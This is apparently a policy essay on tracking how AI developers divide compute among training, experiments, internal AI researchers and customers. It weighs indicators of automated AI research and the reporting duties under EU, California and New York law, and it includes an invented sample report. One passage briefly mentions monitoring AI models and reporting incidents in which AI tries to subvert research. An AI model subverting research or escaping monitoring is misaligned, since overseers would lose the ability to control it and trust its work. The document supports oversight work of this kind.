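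A shortage of chips can also keep final runs small. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a 2025 article from the AI news site Transformer, quotes Josh You of Epoch AI on what a pretraining run of 10²⁷ operations would have required. OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of that year. The run would have needed at least 200,000 and would probably have used about half of the company's chips for three months. At the time, perhaps one data centre in the world, xAI's in Memphis, was big enough to host the whole run. Experiments are easier to fit in because a developer can spread them over smaller sites. A company waiting for a large data centre may run more experiments simply because its chips aren't in one place.

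Shortages of training data could have a similar effect. If a developer has run out of good text for pretraining or good problems for reinforcement learning, a larger run may not be worth its cost. The developer would then use extra chips to look for ways around the shortage.

Sometimes final training hasn't grown because the next large run hasn't happened yet. You didn't expect another pretraining run of 10²⁷ operations until 2027. A run that uses half of a company's chips for three months takes up an eighth of its chip time for the year, so one such run can greatly change the split. Developers also test their methods heavily before committing to a run that size. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer, says a developer wants to be sure the algorithm is right before making the large bet. A surge in experiments may therefore mean that a developer is preparing for a jump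 in hardware use, while the government would conclude the opposite.

A developer's distance from the frontier may also affect how it splits its compute. Companies that follow the leaders can read their papers, train on their models' outputs, or simply learn that something is possible. Denain and Wu reason that these companies should therefore need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. Z.ai doesn't fit, because its split looks much like OpenAI's, so the idea is plausible but unproven.

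If this is right, a follower's ratio of experiment compute to final training compute will rise as the follower catches up and runs out of things to copy, even if methods are improving no faster than before. A follower that relied on copying could also make rapid progress, mostly from better software, while running hardly any experiments, and its ratio would stay low.

### Software-led progress without the pattern

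AI may also reduce the number of experiments that research needs. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. It used eight open-ended AI research tasks, on subjects such as selecting pretraining data and making models resist malicious prompts. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent carried it out on a single H100. Every participant had the same coding agent, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time.

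Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. They compared how much chip time a model and the baseline needed to reach the same score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), roughly equivalent to doing in 17 hours what took the best human 40. A model's attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert's.

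At that rate, 26 units of experiment compute would accomplish as much research as the 60 that Alder and Birch each started with. The ratio of experiment compute to final training compute would fall from 3 to 1.3 while research continued at the same pace. Efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so an annual report could miss several doublings.

A developer might instead keep its chips busy and do more research, but the signal could still disappear. Under the spending formula, if AI makes labour 2.3 times cheaper and experiments 2.3 times more productive, research output rises 2.3-fold while the best division of the budget stays the same for any value of s.

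The result may not carry over fully to a large developer. Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks could be scored quickly and clearly and needed only one chip, whereas real research often lacks a good measure of success. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. The models also didn't have to formulate their own research problems. And because every attempt ran its experiments one after another, the 2.3 figure measures time saved on the same hardware, which isn't quite the same as needing fewer chips.

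*TasteVal* also offers a little evidence on s. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it needed about 28% less chip time to reach the same results, but the total cost was 53% higher. Labour replaced experiments, as one would expect if the two are substitutes. But the statistical interval includes no improvement, and the test used only six of the tasks.

Software-led progress can also go unnoticed because final runs grow along with it. Some improvements show their full value only at large scale, so small experiments understate them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments in which a transformer was about 8 times as compute-efficient as an older type of network at a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2017 gives about 77 times. A developer that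 finds a method like this has a strong reason to build a bigger final run. Its compute for experiments and for final runs could then both triple, leaving the ratio between them unchanged.

Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version, in which better methods add nothing until the training run is large enough to use them. Birch's strategy would then fail completely. They also point out that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. If final runs stopped growing, researchers might look for and find different improvements.

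### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Most of the competing explanations leave traces elsewhere, some in the rest of the split and some outside it:

| Possible cause | Accompanying evidence |
|---|---|
| Lasting improvement in methods | Several successive models match older ones on less compute |
| New training stage | Pretraining shrinks while a later stage grows quickly from a small base |
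| Chip shortage | Rents rise, reserved chips are rarely idle, and large runs wait for a site to open |
| Data shortage | Spending on synthetic data and bought data rises, and runs reuse the same text |
| Gap between large runs | The developer has booked chips for a large run, and the ratio falls once it starts |
| Catching up | The ratio rises at followers but not at the leading developers |
| More efficient experiments | Models improve while experiment compute stays flat or falls |

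Comparing developers helps distinguish a chip shortage from catching up, because a shortage should affect most developers at about the same time, whereas catching up affects only those behind. The dates of final training runs help show whether a developer is between runs. A government could also ask for the size distribution of experiments. If most of the growth is in trials at least a tenth the size of the final run, the developer may be preparing a larger run, or its methods may need testing at scale. Growth in very small trials would be better evidence that the developer can make progress without large blocks of chips.

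Better figures on software efficiency would help most. Tadepalli calculates that knowing how fast efficiency grows would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, while knowing all the model's other inputs together would remove 24%. Cunningham and colleagues want developers to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, and estimates of efficiency at several scales.

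A developer could report each year how many operations its current methods need to match a fixed older model. If Birch can now match last year's 20-unit model with 1.8 units, its A has grown 11-fold. Running the test at two model sizes would show whether the gain depends on scale. The comparison would have to cover a broad set of tasks, including some the developer hasn't seen, because training aimed at a few known tests can make methods look more efficient than they are.

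## When internal use of AI and synthetic data grow

A human researcher who reads results and thinks up the next experiment uses no chips, so that work doesn't appear in a compute split. When an AI agent does the same job, the compute it runs on counts as internal inference, and any experiments it launches count separately. Internal inference is therefore the most direct trace of AI doing research. If it grows, that may mean AI is doing more of the thinking, whereas growth in experiment compute means only that people or AI agents are testing more ideas.

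*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research, including how compute is distributed. It suggests comparing internal inference with external inference, because a company that is simply growing will probably run its models more for both staff and customers.

### From chip-hours to AI workers

Chip-hours mean little to most readers, so a government might want to convert them into a rough number of workers. This takes four steps:

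1. Multiply the chip-hours by 3,600 and by the tokens each chip generates per second, which gives the total number of tokens.
2. Divide by the tokens used per completed task, including those spent on failed attempts.
3. Multiply by the hours a skilled person would need for one such task.
4. Divide by the hours one person works in the period.

Suppose a developer uses 10 million H100-hours for internal inference in a quarter, and each chip generates 500 tokens a second. The chips generate 18 trillion tokens in total. At 5 million tokens per completed task, the developer's AI agents finish 3.6 million tasks. If each task would take a person four hours, the agents do 14.4 million hours of human work. A full-time employee works about 500 hours a quarter, so the agents do the work of about 28,800 full-time employees.

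A compute split would supply only the chip-hours. If the generation speed, tokens per task and hours per task could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the answer could range from about 4,300 to 193,000 people. Developers could narrow this range. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), OpenAI has already reported how often its agents succeed and how often people have to intervene, for tasks of different estimated lengths. Even a precise figure would need careful interpretation, because 28,800 workers who can only do four-hour programming tasks are not equivalent to 28,800 researchers.

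Generation speed depends on how the developer runs the model as well as on the chip. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, works through an example with a 10-trillion-parameter model and 1,000 hypothetical inference chips that together match about 100,000 H100s in arithmetic performance. To generate a token, the chips have to read the whole model from memory, or 5 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter. They can use one reading to produce a token for each of many copies of the agent, but they also have to read each copy's stored context, so adding copies slows all of them down.

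| Arrangement | Copies | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip runs 440 copies | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| Ten chips run 10 copies | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

The same hardware produces about 15 times as many tokens in the first arrangement, but a developer might still prefer the second for research in which each step depends on the one before. The number of copies differs 440-fold between the two, so it is a poor measure of the AI workforce. Total tokens are a better measure, although they don't reflect the benefit of getting an answer quickly.

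Dean's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 shows another way the conversion can go wrong. Dean assumes that 1,000 H100s ran models for about 1,000 employees and generated 250 billion tokens over the year, or about 16 minutes of generation per employee per day. Dean also estimates that these chips performed 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At two operations per parameter for each token, Dean's assumed model of 2 trillion parameters could generate 5 trillion tokens with that many operations, or more than five hours' worth per employee per day. Low utilisation could explain the twentyfold gap, since generation leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, but Dean doesn't mention this. A government that converted operations to tokens without knowing the utilisation could make an equally large error.

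### The AI 2027 forecast

Dean wrote *Compute Forecast* as a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as roughly an 80th-percentile scenario for speed, so its authors thought events would probably move more slowly. Dean is more cautious about the compute split than about the world's supply of chips, and calls the split "a best guess not an informed forecast".

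The forecast starts from OpenAI in 2024 and predicts how the leading company will use its chips up to the end of 2027:

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | January to March 2027 | October to December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| External inference | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
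| Monitoring AI | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| **Total, in H100 equivalents** | **250,000** | **4 million** | **7 million** | **15 million** |

Dean expects the company to start no large pretraining runs in 2027 and to keep improving the model it trained in 2026, mostly through reinforcement learning. Pretraining therefore falls from 24% of all compute in 2024 to 1% at the end of 2027. External inference also loses share, because the company delays releasing its best models while they speed up its own research.

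The chips go mainly to experiments. Dean reasons that once AI has made research labour abundant, a shortage of compute for experiments will hold back progress. Because labour and experiments are hard to substitute for each other in this scenario, running AI researchers never takes more than about 6% of the compute. If there were more of them, they would have too few chips left to test their ideas.

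Internal inference may therefore be an unreliable warning sign. In the scenario, AI makes research 4 times as fast in the first quarter of 2027 and 2,000 times as fast in the last, yet the share of compute that runs AI researchers stays at 6% all year. A government watching the share would see it rise before 2027 and then level off just as AI took over. Chan and colleagues describe a similar problem. AI might do most research tasks while one task still done by humans limits the pace. Automating that task could then speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the measures.

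The ratio of internal to external inference, a measure Chan and colleagues recommend, rises from 0.03 in 2024 to 0.30 in early 2027 and 0.46 at the end of that year. But the rise during 2027 comes entirely from a fall in the share of compute that serves customers, so a company that lost customers could report the same increase. Absolute figures would be somewhat more informative, because they would show that the number of chips running AI researchers more than doubles during 2027.

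The forecast's 2024 figures are also doubtful. They put R&D at about 65% of OpenAI's compute, reasonably close to the 74% that Epoch AI estimated from press reports. But Dean assigns 40% of all compute to training runs, whereas Epoch AI's estimate for the final training runs of released models is only about 7%. Some of the gap must come from definitions, because Dean includes attempts at a next-generation model whether or not they led to a release. Yet the runs Dean describes, 100,000 H100s for four months of pretraining and another two and a half months of reinforcement learning, add up to only 22% of the year's compute. If much of the rest of that 40% was really experiments, then experiments took far more than 4% of compute in 2024, and the predicted jump to 35% would be much smaller.

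### The forecast and events since 2025

No developer has published figures that could test Dean's split directly, but some of the inputs can be compared with later estimates. Dean expected the world to have AI chips equal to 18 million H100s at the end of 2025 and 40 million a year later. Steady growth between those dates gives about 24 million in May 2026, when Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the total at around 20 million. Spending has grown faster than Dean expected. The forecast puts the leading company's 2026 compute spending at $30 billion in one table and $40 billion in another, but OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion. Higher prices probably explain some of the difference, since Dean expected computing capacity to keep getting cheaper, but chip rents rose.

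Estimates of how much AI speeds up research have changed much more abruptly. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 and judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as forecast. A discussion at Second Thoughts points out that this score mostly reflected measures such as benchmark results and data centre construction. The group's own estimate of the speed-up AI was actually providing was only 17% of what it had predicted. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) nevertheless brought its forecasts forward. One forecaster's median date for AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid 2028.

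By November, the group thought AI's contribution to progress was ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). That is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

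METR's estimate is about the pace of progress, so it supports the scenario's timing but not its compute split. But the split could help explain the estimate. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that growth in experiment compute is a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration. METR found that faster growth in training compute wasn't a big part of the explanation, but this doesn't rule out experiment compute. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, so its annual spending on experiments would have roughly quadrupled even if their share had stayed the same.

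Quarterly figures for Anthropic would make this easier to judge. If experiment compute had grown no faster than in earlier years while the pace of progress doubled, Tadepalli's explanation would look weak. If experiment compute had jumped while internal inference grew little, that would suggest AI had contributed less than METR thought. If both had jumped, the figures wouldn't settle the question, because agents that speed up research also give a company a reason to run more experiments.

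### Cheaper inference can hide growth

Even if internal inference stays at the same share of compute spending, AI may be doing far more work, because running a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Suppose a developer's compute budget triples in a year and internal inference stays at 5% of it. Spending on internal inference also triples, and each dollar buys 13 times as much, so that spending covers 39 times as much of the work that AI could already do a year earlier. If the share fell to 2.5%, it would still cover nearly 20 times as much.

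The 13-fold figure is a fall in cost, and only part of it comes from needing less compute. Chip performance per dollar has also been rising by about 49% a year. Removing that improvement leaves a factor of about 9, so a developer that tripled its H100-equivalent hours could do at most about 26 times as much work. The true figure may be lower, because prices could have fallen partly because AI companies accepted smaller profits, which doesn't reduce the compute a developer needs to run its own model.

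Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one analysis in which token prices at a fixed level of performance may have fallen 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. Another analysis found that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of maths problems but only 3.23-fold on a harder set. A developer that tripled its budget over a year could do about 74 times as much work at the 24.5-fold rate, but only about 10 times as much at the 3.23-fold rate.

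These multipliers apply to tasks that older models could already do. Developers' staff tend to switch to the newest model, which may cost as much per token as the previous one. In that case, the tripled budget buys three times as many tokens from a more capable model. Neither 3 nor 39 is a good measure of the increase in research, because the better model can do tasks that older models couldn't, however many copies were run.

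Chips are also improving unevenly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The measure of agent capacity also accounts for memory and the links between chips, which matter more when a model generates text. A report in H100 equivalents based on arithmetic alone would therefore have left out a further 1.8-fold increase in the number of agents the average chip could support.

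A developer could correct for much of this by measuring how many chip-hours its current internal model takes to complete a fixed set of research tasks. If the set took 1,000 chip-hours last year and takes 100 now, the same number of chip-hours now represents ten times as much work of that kind. The developer would need to add harder tasks each year, while keeping some of the old ones, so that readers could also see which work had only just become possible.

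### Growth without more research

Internal inference can also grow without AI doing any more research. A developer's lawyers, accountants and salespeople use its models too, and summarising a contract falls into the same category as an agent's work redesigning a training method. Chan and colleagues suggest using one automatic classifier to label jobs on a cluster and another to sort the logs of internal agents and chats. The second could separate research from office work, although it would have to process a lot of confidential material.

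Testing products on staff has a similar effect. If a company gives all its employees a new assistant a month before launch, internal inference will jump without a matching rise in external inference. After the launch, either the jump should fade or external inference should grow, so launch dates would help readers recognise it.

Monitoring could cause a more lasting increase. Dean assumes that a developer checks half of its models' tokens with a monitoring model that uses a tenth as much compute per token, so monitoring adds about 5% to the compute those models use. If the developer instead checked every token with a model that used as much compute per token as the agents, monitoring would double the total. Unless the developer reported monitoring separately, it would appear to have doubled its use of AI for research when only its monitoring had increased.

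Models may also reason for longer. An agent that uses ten times as many tokens to fix the same bug needs roughly ten times the compute for the same result. The conversion to workers is correct only if the developer updates the number of tokens per completed task. With last year's figure, the agent would count as ten workers. But if longer reasoning lets the agent solve problems that would take a person a week instead of an hour, the extra compute represents more research, and the human hours per task should go up too.

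### Two uses of synthetic data

Developers generate synthetic data mainly to make up for a shortage of good human-written text or to pass skills from one model to the next. In the first case, a model can rewrite the text they have or produce similar material. In the second, a model attempts a hard problem many times, a grader keeps the best answers, and a new model trains on them until it can often solve the problem on its first attempt. The new model can then generate better answers for its successor. This second use lets AI improve AI without a human thinking of each improvement.

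Dean guesses that OpenAI used an average of 50,000 H100s to generate synthetic data in 2024. In his estimate, a large model known as Orion produced 5 trillion tokens, all of which went into training. The smaller GPT-4o produced about 500 trillion, and OpenAI kept roughly one in 16 after search and grading, which added another 30 trillion. By Dean's figures, each token kept from GPT-4o took nearly twice as many operations to produce as one from Orion, because OpenAI discarded most of GPT-4o's output.

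A government that wants to know whether progress is coming from software would draw different conclusions from the two uses of synthetic data. A developer that is short of text needs more synthetic data mainly because it is planning bigger training runs, so synthetic data and final training runs should grow together, which is progress through hardware. When a developer is using synthetic data to pass on skills, the amount can grow while final training runs stay level, and the newest model probably generates most of it.

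Even in the second case, the progress may depend on hardware more than it seems to. Suppose a developer uses 20 units of compute for synthetic data and 20 for a final run, and the result matches a model that would have taken 60 units with the old methods. If C, the physical compute in the formula for effective compute, counts only the final run, software efficiency has tripled. If C includes the synthetic data, efficiency has grown by only half. In the first calculation, the gain attributed to software partly comes from the compute used for synthetic data, so limiting the developer's access to chips would reduce it.

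A high level of synthetic data generation also proves little by itself. Even the non-profit that developed Olmo 3 spent millions of chip-hours on it. In Dean's forecast, synthetic data's share of compute rises only from 20% in 2024 to 22% at the end of 2027, even though AI has taken over research by then. The compute used for synthetic data grows about 66-fold, but compute for nearly every other use grows by a similar factor.

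Synthetic data is therefore a weaker indicator than internal inference, and its total is hard to interpret without some detail. The most useful details would be how many tokens were generated and kept, which model produced them, and which stage of training used them. A rise in heavily filtered answers from an unreleased model, used for reinforcement learning or other late stages, would suggest that AI was improving its successors, whereas a rise in lightly rewritten web text for pretraining would not.

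### Measures to report alongside the split

Chan and colleagues' 14 measures include tests of AI's research ability, staff surveys, records of AI misbehaviour and facts about how a company is organised. Several would help a government interpret growth in internal inference:

| Measure | What it would add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for a fixed level of performance | Whether each chip-hour is producing more | Doesn't identify the cause of the improvement |
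| Compute as a share of R&D spending | How compute is growing relative to pay | Also rises with larger training runs or higher chip prices |
| Number of researchers, by team | Whether AI is replacing people | May go on rising until AI can do nearly everything |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether they are moving from doing research to directing and checking AI | Needs tracking software, which raises privacy concerns |
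| Staff estimates of AI's speed-up | Which kinds of work AI is speeding up | Subjective |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | Whether agents can start training runs themselves | Practice may differ from the written rules |

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments receive confidential reports on the compute split, compute's share of R&D spending, the use of AI in important decisions, and incidents in which AI tries to subvert research. The last two would be valuable for judging whether people are still in control, but less useful for telling whether progress is coming from software or hardware.

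For that purpose, the best measures to report alongside the split are probably compute efficiency, the number of researchers and their pay. Efficiency should cover both training and inference, as Chan and colleagues suggest. Training efficiency is the closest to a direct measure of software progress, and inference efficiency corrects for the decline in compute needed for AI work.

Reporting researchers' pay is useful because compute's share of R&D spending can mislead on its own. Suppose a developer spends $8 billion on R&D compute, including $0.8 billion on internal inference, and $2 billion on researchers' pay. Ignoring other costs, compute is 80% of its R&D spending. If it adds an $8 billion training run the next year and changes nothing else, the share rises to 89%, although AI is doing no more of the research. A narrower ratio, internal inference divided by the sum of internal inference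 and pay, stays at 29% in both years. It would rise if the developer spent more on running AI researchers relative to employing people. Because AI work keeps getting cheaper, the ratio would still understate AI's share of the work.

Staff surveys are cheap, and forecasters already rely on similar figures. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to forecast the automation of programming from how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, so that zero means no effect, and calculate how quickly the remainder doubles. But in the November update, Lifland and colleagues warn that such self-reports may be too optimistic. A survey would be more useful alongside a record of how researchers spend their time, perhaps from a sample of staff once a year. If people reported large gains but still spent most of the week writing code themselves,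 the government would have reason to doubt the survey.

Companies have begun to publish some of this information. OpenAI has reported productivity, the pace of experiments, researchers' use of coding agents and its agents' success rates. Anthropic has reported productivity, AI's role in development and the resources it uses. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that neither has proposed a level at which these measures should trigger limits. Internal inference's share stays flat at 6% in Dean's forecast, which is a reason not to base such a limit on that share alone. Crossing a limit based on several measures, such as a rapid improvement in efficiency together with a falling number of researchers, would be harder to miss.

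## What developers must report now, and what a report on the split would contain

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the main state laws in the United States require developers to report how they divide their compute. The EU collects a training compute figure for individual models. California and New York use training compute to decide which companies their laws cover, but don't collect compute figures from those companies.

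### Duties in the European Union

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ training operations, or after the developer learns that it will. The notification must include evidence of this, which in practice means an estimate of the model's training compute. The Commission publishes a list of these models, but the Act doesn't require it to publish their compute.

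Developers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation, which under Annex XI of the Act must include the computing resources used for training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. They give it to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. Companies that build products on a model receive a shorter document without a compute figure.

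Both duties apply to one model at a time. The Commission's counting rules exclude exploratory research, and neither duty covers compute used to serve customers. Birch, the hypothetical developer that kept its final run at 20 units while its experiments grew from 60 to 260, could have filed the same compute figure in both years.

### Duties in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, but neither has to state the model's training compute, so readers learn only that it exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

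SB 53 comes closest to covering the compute split in its rules on internal use. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another schedule it sets out in writing. The law defines catastrophic risk by its consequences, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A developer that ran ten times as many research agents as in the previous quarter, but judged the risk unchanged, wouldn't have to mention the increase. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

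The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models, so each company would have had to add up that spending. Amendments later replaced this test with California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. From 1 January 2027, developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can make rules, so it may be able to ask for compute figures later.

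| Law | Compute figure obtained | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notification | Training compute of each model above 10²⁵ operations | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, documentation | Training compute, training time and energy for each general-purpose model, with an open-source exemption | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| California's SB 53 | None | – |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None | – |

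*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices because they know most about the risks, but requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can check. The report notes that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, and that California will need to respond to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research. Reporting the compute split would suit this approach, since only the companies have this evidence and a government could use it without telling them how to do research.

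### The abandoned federal duty

A US federal reporting requirement briefly covered more than training. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about current and planned training of models above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also required owners of large computing clusters to report the location and total computing power of each. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or 50,000 at 8-bit.

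In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make this reporting regular. Every quarter, companies would have had to notify the department of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months, and then answer its questions within 30 days. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalized the rule.

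Under the two duties, the government would have learned the size of the largest training runs and the capacity of the largest clusters. Neither figure would have shown how much compute went to experiments and how much to serving customers.

Trump's AI order followed on 2 June 2026 and set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before their release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*).

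### Current openings

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) is also voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed it on 29 September 2026. It has four layers: internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). None of these layers concerns how developers split compute.

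The companies have since agreed on dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Each is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold the first board committee meeting by then. Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish their work.

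The accord could still lead to a report on the split. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to agree on categories for compute. The new auditors may also need the job logs, because they have to know which training runs took place to check whether controls worked during training.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed binding rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation built on five principles, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises:

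- a risk assessment each time a frontier model starts training or internal use
- mandatory testing, with the power to block releases and internal training
- outside evaluators working inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do
- a waiting period before a much more capable model can help improve the next one
- capability thresholds that a model may pass only with matching gains in safety

None of the five would require developers to report their compute split, but the waiting period would be hard to enforce without some of that information. Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). During the wait, Anthropic's staff can use the new model for safety and security work but not for research on making future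 models more capable. A regulator enforcing a similar rule would need to see how much compute the developer used for internal inference, broken down by model and purpose.

Only one recent proposal would regulate the split itself. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests that companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish. That leaves 5% for everything else, including final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute for R&D in 2025. Under the proposed split, with the same total compute, OpenAI could have used only about a tenth of that amount for R&D other than published safety research.

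A law of this kind would need an accurate split from the first day, because a company at 68% would be breaking it. A government that only wants to know whether progress is becoming software-led can accept larger errors, so it could start collecting figures sooner.

### Who would file, and when

A threshold based on R&D compute would be a better way to choose who files than one based on training compute, which would miss a developer that made rapid progress with small final runs. An R&D threshold would also exempt a company that only runs other developers' models for customers, however many chips it had.

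The threshold should probably be relative, such as a tenth of the largest filer's R&D compute in the previous year. If that filer had been OpenAI in 2025, the threshold would have been about $800 million. Based on the published estimates, Anthropic would have had to file, but MiniMax and Z.ai would not. The government would measure the threshold in H100-equivalent hours and announce it each year.

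Setting the threshold relative to the largest training run also keeps the number of developers who must report manageable. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, compared with about two in April 2025. A threshold covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run would instead capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year.

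The filer should be the whole corporate group, and the report should cover all the chips it uses to develop and serve AI, whether owned or rented, in any country. Otherwise, a developer could avoid reporting its experiments by moving them to a subsidiary abroad.

Reports should be quarterly, due perhaps 45 days after the quarter ends. An annual report could arrive more than a year after a change began, and large developers already send California their summaries every three months by default. Each report should also give totals for the last four quarters, to smooth out the effect of large runs.

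### A sample report

The table shows the main page of the July to September 2027 report from Cedar, an invented developer. Cedar counts chip-hours by chip type, and the government converts them to millions of H100-equivalent hours.

| Use | Jul–Sep 2026, first reported | Jul–Sep 2026, restated | Jul–Sep 2027 | Stated error, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Making models** | **200** | **200** | **260** | **±10%** |
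| Final training runs | 150 | 90 | 120 | ±5% |
| Large abandoned runs | 0 | 60 | 0 | – |
| Teacher models | 0 | 0 | 40 | ±5% |
| Synthetic data | 50 | 50 | 100 | ±15% |
| **Research and internal use** | **155** | **155** | **450** | **±10%** |
| Experiments | 120 | 120 | 330 | ±15% |
| Evaluation | 15 | 15 | 30 | ±25% |
| Internal inference | 20 | 20 | 90 | ±25% |
| **Serving customers** | **210** | **210** | **420** | **±3%** |
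| **Chips no job had reserved** | **25** | **25** | **50** | **±3%** |
| **Total** | **590** | **590** | **1,180** | **±1%** |

The total is equivalent to about 534,000 H100s running for the whole quarter, twice as many as a year earlier. Customers used 36% of the compute in both years.

Cedar restated its 2026 figures because it cancelled a model after first reporting them. It moved the model's 60 million hours from final training to large abandoned runs. With the restated figures, the ratio of experiments to final training roughly doubled, from 1.3 to 2.75. With the original figures, it would appear to have more than tripled, from 0.8. The cancellation didn't affect the group totals, which is a good reason to list abandoned runs and teacher models under "making models".

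Definitions will also change. If the government later decides that teacher models are experiments, Cedar should report its figures under both definitions for four quarters and recalculate at least the previous two years. This is easy when teacher models have a separate line, since only those 40 million hours have to move to experiments.

The stated error margins are larger for the parts than for the total because most mistakes are in classification. If Cedar records an experiment as evaluation, the evaluation line is too high and the experiments line is too low by the same amount, so the total stays correct. Each developer should explain how it estimated its error margins, for example by having a second team classify a random sample of jobs.

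Cedar should explain any line that changes by more than 25% from the previous year and makes up at least 2% of the total. For example, it might report that most of the extra experiments were large trials to prepare for a final run in January 2028.

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model from November 2026 until at least January 2027 to improve security and alignment. If it uses the freed chips for experiments, its split for the last quarter of 2026 will look like a move towards software-led progress unless the company explains that it has only postponed a large run.

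A second page would hold the facts that don't fit the table. For each final training run and large abandoned run, Cedar would give the dates, the number of operations and the number format. If its 120 million hours produced 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations with 16-bit numbers, the government could work out that utilisation was about 30%.

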